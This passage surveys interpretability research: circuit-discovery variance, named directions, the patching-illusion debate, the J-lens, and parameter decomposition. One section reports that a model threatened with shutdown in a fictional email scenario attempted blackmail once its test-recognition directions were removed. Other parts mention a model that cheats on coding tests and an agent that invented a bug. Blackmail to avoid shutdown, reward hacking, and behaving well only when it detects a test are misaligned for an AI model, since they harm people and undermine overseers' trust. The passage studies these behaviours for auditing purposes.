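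They then tested whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They redrew the dataset 100 times, paraphrased the prompts, varied the noise used to corrupt the inputs, and patched in average activations instead of corrupted ones. Nearly every type of change produced substantially different circuits. The last step of the search adds to this variation, because when two connections have similar scores, a small change in those scores can put one in the circuit and leave the other out.

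The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by intervening on them. In the four larger models tested, ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to do comparably well. The number of connections in a circuit therefore means little without naming the method used to find it.

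Some newer methods give more consistent results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP and applies it to four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. The resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the same problem in image classifiers by keeping only components that the search selects often enough across many random deletions. Its circuits stayed very similar over 40 repetitions. However, a stable method can still miss the same component every time. For example, a method that scores components only in the intact model may consistently miss a dormant backup.

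Some of the variation may instead come from real differences in how models handle different prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and searches for each template's circuit separately. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) groups prompts for the name task by the components and signals that models use to process them. The prompts grouped first by template and then by language, so an English prompt could have more in common with a Spanish prompt that shared its template than with an English prompt that didn't.

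*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another, and finds that it often does not. In all three models tested, there were pairs of variants of the name task for which neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. The paper presents these pairs as its strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms.

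Such failures could also come from incomplete circuits. Suppose a model outputs max(h₁, h₂, h₃). On one type of prompt, heads 1 and 2 both output 4 and head 3 outputs 0. On another type, heads 1 and 3 both output 4 and head 2 outputs 0. A circuit with only head 2 works on the first type, and a circuit with only head 3 works on the second. These circuits share no heads and each fails on the other type of prompt, even though the model takes the same maximum on both. Head 1 alone would work for both types. So researchers should check whether each circuit omits a redundant part before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

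There is also evidence that different prompts can share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found by EAP-IG on one band of inputs worked no better on that band than on the others. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions for it. Some attention heads were used for both kinds of prompt and produced the same outputs in each case. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

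A circuit that works on every prompt for a task may still not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes to check this by removing the circuits for several tasks in turn. If removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does, the search may have found parts that the model needs for almost everything.

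## Named internal states in language models: from direction to cause

A model's architecture sets the boundaries between attention heads. Researchers also look for the causes of behaviour in directions in the activations, which have no such boundaries and which researchers name themselves. For example, they might call a direction "evaluation awareness" because a model's activations lie further along it when a prompt looks like a test. Removing the direction can show whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, but only if the name is right; otherwise, the experiment shows something else.

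### How a direction gets its name

Researchers can find a direction by comparing prompts that resemble tests with prompts that resemble ordinary use. They either take the difference between the two sets' average activations or train a linear probe to tell the sets apart. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labeled prompts, and researchers name each of its features after reading the texts that activate it most.

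If a direction also separates new prompts, the difference between the two sets is decodable. What the direction represents is a further hypothesis, because the sets may differ in several ways. Suppose the activations are (e, f), where e stands for being a test and f for sounding artificial. If they are (1, 1) on the test prompts and (0, 0) on the others, the contrast gives the direction (1, 1). Suppose also that the model's caution equals f. Subtracting (1, 1) on a test prompt then lowers caution from 1 to 0 by removing f, but this can look like an effect of evaluation awareness because e is removed too. On a realistic test, with e = 1 and f = 0, caution would be 0, which would show that it doesn't depend on e.

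Successful steering alone therefore does not show that the model uses the named information. Researchers also have to rule out other changes made by the steering as the cause of the effect.

### Many directions, one effect

Even a steering vector that works perfectly is not unique. For a small strength α, adding αv to the activations changes a behavioural score F by about

ΔF ≈ α ∇F·v,

where ∇F is the gradient of the score. All vectors with the same inner product with ∇F have the same effect. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, this leaves 767 dimensions free. In the caution example, (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−5, 1) all raise caution equally, although the last one strongly lowers e. Measuring more behaviours narrows the choice, but it can't determine the part of the vector that no later component reads.

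Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem because, as Hu and colleagues note, their features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. For instance, an autoencoder with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents the activation (1, 1) as two features of strength 1. A larger autoencoder might also have the feature (1, 1)/√2 and represent the same activation with that feature alone, at strength √2. Both reconstructions are exact, but a common sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths, favors the single feature (about 1.41, versus 2 for the pair). A researcher using the smaller autoencoder might then report two states, "test" and "artificial", while one using the larger would report a single state, "obvious test".

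### The patching illusion

Patching along a direction might seem safer than steering, because the amount added comes from real inputs. For a unit vector d, researchers replace the part of the activation h that lies along d with the corresponding part of h′, the activation from another run:

h_patched = h + (d·h′ − d·h)d.

However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

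Patching along a direction can make a network's output follow a label that the network never used. Suppose a network has two hidden units, where h₁ is 1 or −1 depending on the label, h₂ is 0 on all data, and the output is h₂. Patching h₁ alone changes nothing because the output does not depend on it, and patching h₂ alone changes nothing because it never varies. But patching along d = (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (1, 0) into (−1, 0) changes the output. The projections onto d are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 d = (1, 1) and produces (0, 1), which changes the output from 0 to 1. Patching from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) gives an output of −1, so the output now follows the label of the source input.

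Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h₁ causally disconnected and one like h₂ dormant. Their example adds a third unit, h₃, that carries the signal. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Patching h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 between the same inputs gives the activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Changing the output by patching along a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction normally carries the signal.

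A similar case occurs in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name mover heads a signal about which of the two name positions to avoid. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work found no significant contribution from it. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the rest of the model.

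Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find the single direction that, when patched, best switched the positional signal. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patched activations | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
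| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP's hidden activity removes nearly half of the logit difference, but replacing all of that activity pushes the model slightly the other way. If the MLP normally passed on the signal, replacing all of its hidden activity should also push the model toward the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction works through a dormant pathway, whereas further tests supported the direction in the residual stream.

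The same effect may explain why fact editing works in layers that causal tracing does not identify. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit could therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a network can carry the same quantity in several ways at once. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and (0, 0, 1) contributes x. The output is then

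x − x + x = x,

and the disputed patch replaces the first x with the new value. On this description, the patch has found a real copy of the signal, which another direction normally cancels.

Makelov and colleagues mention this reading and accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles. They argue that a transformer is different because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains copies that cancel perfectly. Their conclusion therefore depends on treating the components as natural units of explanation.

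In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the test in the table's third row, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. Even h₃ seems to fail this test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with the remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch keeps only 20% of its original effect.

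That calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length, but the patching formula assumes a unit vector. With the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here it restores the full effect. The test still fails to separate the two directions in this network, because removing the disconnected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 and rescaling gives the same unit vector. The network has only one output, so only one hidden direction can affect it. The MLP in GPT-2 can influence up to 768 dimensions, so the test can be more informative there.

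Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They think a patch that switches 4.2% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure, since their own method has reached about 85% on another model and task. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, noting that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together switch the answer reliably.

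The patch moved GPT-2's activations outside their normal range, which is a reason for caution but does not settle whether the patch revealed the model's normal mechanism. In the small network, patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce because h₁ and h₃ are always equal on real inputs. Yet everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Whether a patch reveals the normal mechanism depends on how the unpatched network works, which cannot be determined from unusual activations alone.

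### Directions named after words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid choosing contrasting prompts by naming directions after the words they make a model more likely to produce. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and average over a thousand prompts:

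J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one vector for each token. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If v is the vector for "spider", adding a small vector δ to the activations at layer ℓ changes the "spider" score by about v·δ on average, before a final normalisation step.

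Each name therefore has a causal meaning from the start, but it describes only an average effect on what the model might write. It doesn't show whether the model is using the concept on a particular prompt. Concepts without a single-token name are also harder to find. For instance, "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black".

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a sum of J-lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues limit the possible sums by allowing only a few vectors at a time, typically no more than 25, and no negative weights. They call the set of activations that can be written this way the J-space. It usually accounts for a small share of the variance in the model's activations, and never more than 10%.

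Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-space works like a global workspace. In global workspace theory, from neuroscience, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity of function, not of full architecture, and take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, commented on the research while it was under way, and the report changed partly in response to their queries.

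### Does the model reason with them?

To test whether J-lens vectors do more than prepare the next word, Gurnee and colleagues used questions with an unstated intermediate step. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

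The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point.

They then asked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part and a remainder, and repeated the swap with each:

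| Part of the vector swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-space part (10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

As with the hard features in the parity networks, a small part of the variance has a large effect. The last row also suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

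The J-space part may succeed often partly because of how Gurnee and colleagues chose it. J-lens vectors are directions to which the output is sensitive on average, and the next MLP layer amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this amplification as a sign that the model broadcasts the vectors' content. But amplification also allows a push along these vectors to have a larger effect than an equally strong push in another direction, whether or not the vectors form a workspace. General sensitivity would not, however, explain why the answer changes specifically to the number of legs on an ant.

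### The same state in different tasks

A workspace should make one representation available to many processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one country for another in prompts about its capital, language, continent and other properties, and did the same with months, animals and number words. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the vectors for single number tokens.

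Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101 of 192. The first swap may have been too weak, but a stronger swap can also create states that do not normally occur. For example, if the coordinates for the original and replacement concepts are (3, 0), an ordinary swap gives (0, 3) and a double-strength swap gives (−3, 6).

Another experiment shows that a state can be present during several tasks but affect the model's output in only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that didn't name their own language, such as a passage in Spanish, and replaced its internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed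 a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all these tasks, and the pattern held over eight passages.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can handle routine tasks without the J-space. However, they made the swap only on the question tokens, so the model could still have obtained the language from the passage. In a related experiment, they intervened at every position while the model either reported the length of a line of text or continued text with regular line breaks. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the reported length but not the position of the line break. In the line-break task, though, number words were almost absent from the J-lens, so the swap had little to replace. The model can therefore use a count that the J-lens does not reveal, but the experiment does not show whether it would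 ignore one that appears there.

A direction's role can also change between layers. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that implied a concept, such as France, and asked the model either to name it or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's vector in late layers made the model less likely to produce the concept's name in both cases. Removing it in earlier layers left naming largely intact, but made the model about five times as likely to produce the concept's name when asked for something else. Inhibiting another concept's vector by the same amount had a significantly smaller effect. So the early state seems to help the model avoid the word while the late state promotes it, and using a single name for both states would obscure this difference.

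There is some evidence about how these states depend on other components. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of attention heads that pass J-space content between positions. When they injected a concept into the prompt and asked the model what thought it detected, removing these heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the process that first places a concept in the J-space, so the account of the mechanism is incomplete.

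### Evaluation awareness and blackmail

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on evaluation awareness, using a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, an assistant with access to company email, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Some models respond to such scenarios with blackmail. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

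They collected words that indicated that the scenario was artificial, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and removed the corresponding directions from the workspace layers at every position. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal:

| | Intact model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
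| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is "one causal contributor" to the model's good behaviour here. In most runs without these directions, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, often on ethical grounds.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs were independent and the removal had no effect, all 13 attempts would occur in the altered runs only about once in 10,000 repetitions of the experiment. But the runs came from six versions of one scenario, and Gurnee and colleagues chose the words from J-lens readings on those same six prompts, so it is less clear how well the directions would work in other scenarios.

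It is also unclear what the removal took away. J-lens vectors for "fake" and "testing" make the model more likely to write those words, so removing them should make it say less often that the scenario is a test, even if the model still recognises the test. The model reasons in writing before it acts, and its later steps depend on what it has written, so blackmail could become more likely because the model no longer writes down its suspicion, even if it still has one. To avoid a similar confusion in their broader J-space ablations, Gurnee and colleagues spared the vectors for words that the intact model was likely to produce next, but here they removed the vectors for a fixed list of words everywhere.

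Stated awareness may not be the whole explanation. In the intact model, about 52 of the 180 runs contained no statement that the scenario was a test, yet none led to blackmail. At the 7% rate seen after the removal, about four of them would have. The model may have recognised the test silently in these runs, which would support the interpretation of Gurnee and colleagues. Or the removal may have changed something besides evaluation awareness, such as the model's general ability to doubt what it reads. The numbers are small, and rates may differ across the six prompts.

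Two more comparisons would help separate these explanations. Removing the same number of unrelated but equally active J-lens directions would show how often general disruption leads to blackmail. Removing the original directions while holding the written reasoning fixed would show whether they influence the decision directly or mainly through the text.

### A comparison with an untrained copy

A separate experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has a stronger control for general disruption. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interrupting it or asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1.

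After training, ethical words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-lens. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. Since the removal did not make the original model more dishonest, much of the trained model's improvement seems to depend on these directions. In a second test, removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the trained model's increase could be a general effect of the removal.

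The names Gurnee and colleagues give to internal states call for more caution where they only read the J-lens. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests. These words were almost absent in a comparison model. Gurnee and colleagues describe the pattern as a representation of deceptive intent. But it appeared after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before it learned to cheat on the tests through reinforcement learning. The words could reflect the subject of those documents, an intention to deceive, or both.

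Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens as one of several tools for auditing models. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, since a monitored state and a behaviour can each occur without the other.

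## Reading mechanisms from the weights instead of the activations

Researchers usually find a named direction by recording activations on a collection of texts, so the direction may reflect patterns in the texts that the model never uses. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) raise this objection to methods that break up one layer's activations in isolation, including sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis. These methods look for features that describe the activations compactly. Those can differ from the features Chughtai and Bushnaq want, which give the simplest account of the model's computation.

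### Structure that the model does not use

Suppose a network copies two inputs into its hidden layer, h = (x, y), and outputs x + y. If every data point satisfies y = x², the hidden activations lie on a parabola. A researcher might think the network has learned this curve, although it treats x and y as independent. Real data contain many such regularities, and a model can use only some of them.

A network's own computation can also leave by-products in its activations that don't affect the output. For example, a network can compute |x| as h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the difference h₁ − h₂ equals x and has a variance of 2.5, while the sum has a variance of 0.25. Principal component analysis therefore ranks the difference first, but the output depends only on the sum. The readout weights (1, 1) show which direction matters in this small network.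 That direction would be much harder to find in a large layer that performs thousands of overlapping computations.

Sparse autoencoders may also merge features that the model keeps separate, because their training favours having few features active at once. Even if later layers use an object's colour and shape separately, an autoencoder with four features would tend to learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". The activations are consistent with both the separate and the merged features, so they can't show which the model uses.

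Features found this way may still be easy to name. Automated interpretability scores measure how well a written explanation matches a feature's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not separate trained models from random ones, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature belongs to a learned mechanism.

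In the discussion below the post, some other researchers pointed out that steering or removing a feature can show whether the model uses it. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this as partial evidence, but a direction that is merely close to the model's own feature may pass the same test.

Another reply was that "red square" and "red circle" together contain the same information as "red", so the grouping matters little. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that individual neurons also contain all the information, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find the right grouping. But researchers might still be able to use an imperfect grouping to identify which concepts are present, which they can't do by looking at individual neurons.

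Another objection is that weights have no meaning without data. The same classifier weights may be safe on one problem and unsafe on another, depending on what the inputs represent.

Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that theirs is "not a knockdown argument". Their examples show that one layer's activations may not determine the model's features, but because the examples are hypothetical, they don't show how often this causes problems in trained models. The objection also applies less to methods that use later layers, such as the J-lens, which relies on gradients.

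### How the Pizza network doubles an angle

A network's weights can reveal how it performs a step when its activations show only the result. In modular addition, the Pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle and then doubles the midpoint's angle. Running the middle layer on all 3,481 input pairs confirms the doubling but does not explain how the ReLUs achieve it. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out from the weights of a network with 512 hidden units.

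Most units handle a single frequency. Let s = w(a + b)/2 be the midpoint's angle. Apart from a scale factor, a unit's activation is max(0, cos(s + φ)), where the phase φ differs between units. The unit's output weight for the candidate answer c follows cos(wc + ψ), and Yip and colleagues found that ψ is almost exactly 2φ.

The phases are spread around the whole circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

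∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. The result is largest when c is the correct answer.

To check the identity, we can substitute u = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(2u − (2s − wc)), whose odd part in u integrates to zero. This leaves cos(2s − wc) times the integral of cos u cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. If ψ were equal to φ instead, the same sum would give (π/2) cos(s − wc), which peaks at the midpoint's own angle, so the angle doubles because the phase in the weights is doubled.

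This account provides a guarantee for all inputs without running the network on each one. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits the error of each rectangle. With 100 evenly spaced phases, the total error is at most about 0.20, compared with a peak of 0.67. Yip and colleagues calculated such bounds from the trained weights in time proportional to the number of parameters, and the bounds were tight enough to be informative. They report that their results extend to another 150 transformers.

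Yip and colleagues also conclude that the networks use signals at twice each main frequency to compensate on nearly opposite inputs, where the main signal almost vanishes. Zhong and colleagues found that circles at these doubled frequencies give low accuracy on their own, but even a weak signal can matter on such inputs.

However, the analysis depended on earlier work. Other researchers had already found the circles, so Yip and colleagues knew to describe the weights by frequency and phase.

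### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to find meaningful parts of the weights automatically. It divides a weight matrix into a sum of simple components,

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where each component reads the input along v_c and writes to the output along u_c. Such a component is called a rank-one matrix.

A layer that copies two inputs has the identity matrix as its weights. Two ways to divide it are

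split A: (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

split B: ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ.

On the input (1, 0), split A needs only its first component, while split B needs both, because they output (½, ½) and (½, −½). Split A needs fewer components if only one input is active at a time, but split B needs fewer if all the data are multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1).

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version of the method, which uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, but these estimates are not always accurate. Each component also spanned the entire network and took as much memory as the original model. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one components and random ablations. Their version was less sensitive to training settings and better at recovering known mechanisms, but they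 tested it only on toy models.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and applied the method to a small language model. Training aims for four properties:

1. The components add up to the original weights. A remainder makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. Few components are needed on any input. A second network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1, and a penalty keeps these values low.
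3. The output stays the same however strongly the unneeded components are switched on. Each component is multiplied by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength.
4. Each component is simple. Besides using rank-one matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues penalise components that are needed on many inputs.

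The third property is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unneeded components are off. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so the method has to count both as important.

This strictness also excludes lookup tables. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example that gives the right output for that example alone, then add one more component to make the total equal the original weights. Switching on only the matching component would give perfect outputs but reveal nothing about the network. When the other components are also partly on, they interfere and make the output wrong.

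### A decomposed language model

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 had more than negligible importance. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each position in a text.

The number of active components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across runs in which the number available varied eightfold. With transcoders, which imitate a layer using sparse features, the number of features grew roughly in line with capacity, and further tests suggested that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features.

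Many of the attention components spanned several heads. Removing one component sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing others from the same weight matrix had very little effect on it. That component's weights were largest in one head but substantial in others, so a search that treats heads as indivisible units would give a more complicated description of this behaviour.

The strict ablation test also affected what counted as a circuit. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 14 components that made this prediction when they switched everything else off. The circuit failed completely when they switched the other components back on in damaging combinations. Under the strict test, even the similar prediction after "< u" required 162 components.

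But the decomposition only partly meets its own requirements. The table compares the original model with versions built from the components without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as each version.

| Components in use | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
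| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Worst-case ablations do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Ablating some sets of supposedly unimportant components can therefore destroy the model's predictions.

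Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because a thorough search can add up tiny effects from many idle components. They do not know how much robustness is enough. This matters because the third property is their main reason for treating the components as mechanisms rather than as a convenient description.

### Does the choice of data still matter?

Weights alone do not determine their decomposition. For example, which split of the identity matrix is sparser depends on the data. Moving from activations to weights therefore reduces the dependence on data that Chughtai and Bushnaq criticise, but does not remove it.

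The importance values also depend on activations, because the network that assigns them takes activations from every layer of the model as input. Based on its stated dimensions, that network's layers contain about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the whole model it helps to explain.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) make the choice of data explicit by decomposing only the mechanisms needed for selected inputs and leaving everything else in a catch-all component. This component stays on for general text, but the network must work without it on the selected inputs.

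For the four-layer model, they selected CSS, a language for styling web pages, and obtained 1,638 components using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model containing only these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but not on other languages (a divergence of 2 or more).

They also decomposed a 12-layer model on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Swapping the write directions of two pairs of components made the model complete each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised for this swap, so the result is good evidence that the components carry these associations. But the two completions are short memorised sequences, which Vigouroux and Sharkey consider relatively easy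 to edit.

This result depended on including general text in the training data. A decomposition trained on the two lines alone reproduced the completions, but removing any of its components badly disrupted other text. The two lines constrain a component only in the directions that their activations use, and leave it arbitrary in other directions.

### Ambiguities in the weights

Rescaling or duplicating hidden units can change a network's weights without changing the function it computes, so matching two networks weight by weight can miss a shared mechanism. The full decomposition was also not very stable across runs on the same model. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that runs from different random seeds had an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions. Their targeted runs on the two Python lines agreed much more closely.

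Redundant mechanisms create another ambiguity. Suppose a model outputs max(h₁, h₂), and both heads produce 4. A decomposition could mark only head 1 as needed. The output would stay at 4 for every permitted strength of head 2, so all the ablation tests would succeed. Marking only head 2 as needed would work equally well. Either result omits a real backup, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that decompositions may lose redundant mechanisms this way.

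The simplicity requirement does not resolve these ambiguities, because there is no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Even a rank-one component can combine unrelated roles. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of components that did one thing for inputs along the read direction and another for inputs in the opposite direction. They introduced the penalty on frequent use partly to separate such roles, but they do not claim it is the best choice.

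Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to narrow the choice of weight components. Each component turns on and off together with a sparse feature of the activations. Training also compares the components' combined output with the original matrix's output, instead of relying on the model's final output.

They compared this method with the one from Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix in each of three models. A language model saw four examples that activated a component and one that activated a different component, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

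| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

The scores suggest that the earlier method does not yet extend well to larger models, at least in this implementation. But they measure whether a component's examples look alike, not what the component does. Removing components from the weights gives better evidence of that. With the new method, removals aimed at a single feature in Qwen-3-8B were 6.7 times as selective as random removals, compared with 0.9 times for the old method.

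Cao and colleagues also left out the ablation requirement, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components may therefore depend on one another in ways the original method was designed to exclude. Their switches come from features fitted to activations, so Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection partly applies again.

### Cost and missing interactions

Researchers accept activation methods partly because they scale better than weight-based methods. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues fully decomposed a model with 67 million parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that frontier language models would require scaling up by several more orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the results against. Targeted decomposition takes less compute,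 but researchers must already know which inputs to study.

Even a decomposition that was stable and practical to compute would leave part of the mechanism unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues can estimate how strongly one component influences another on a given prompt, but calculating the output also requires the rules by which components combine at each nonlinear unit. The integral gives such a rule for the Pizza network. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on these interactions.
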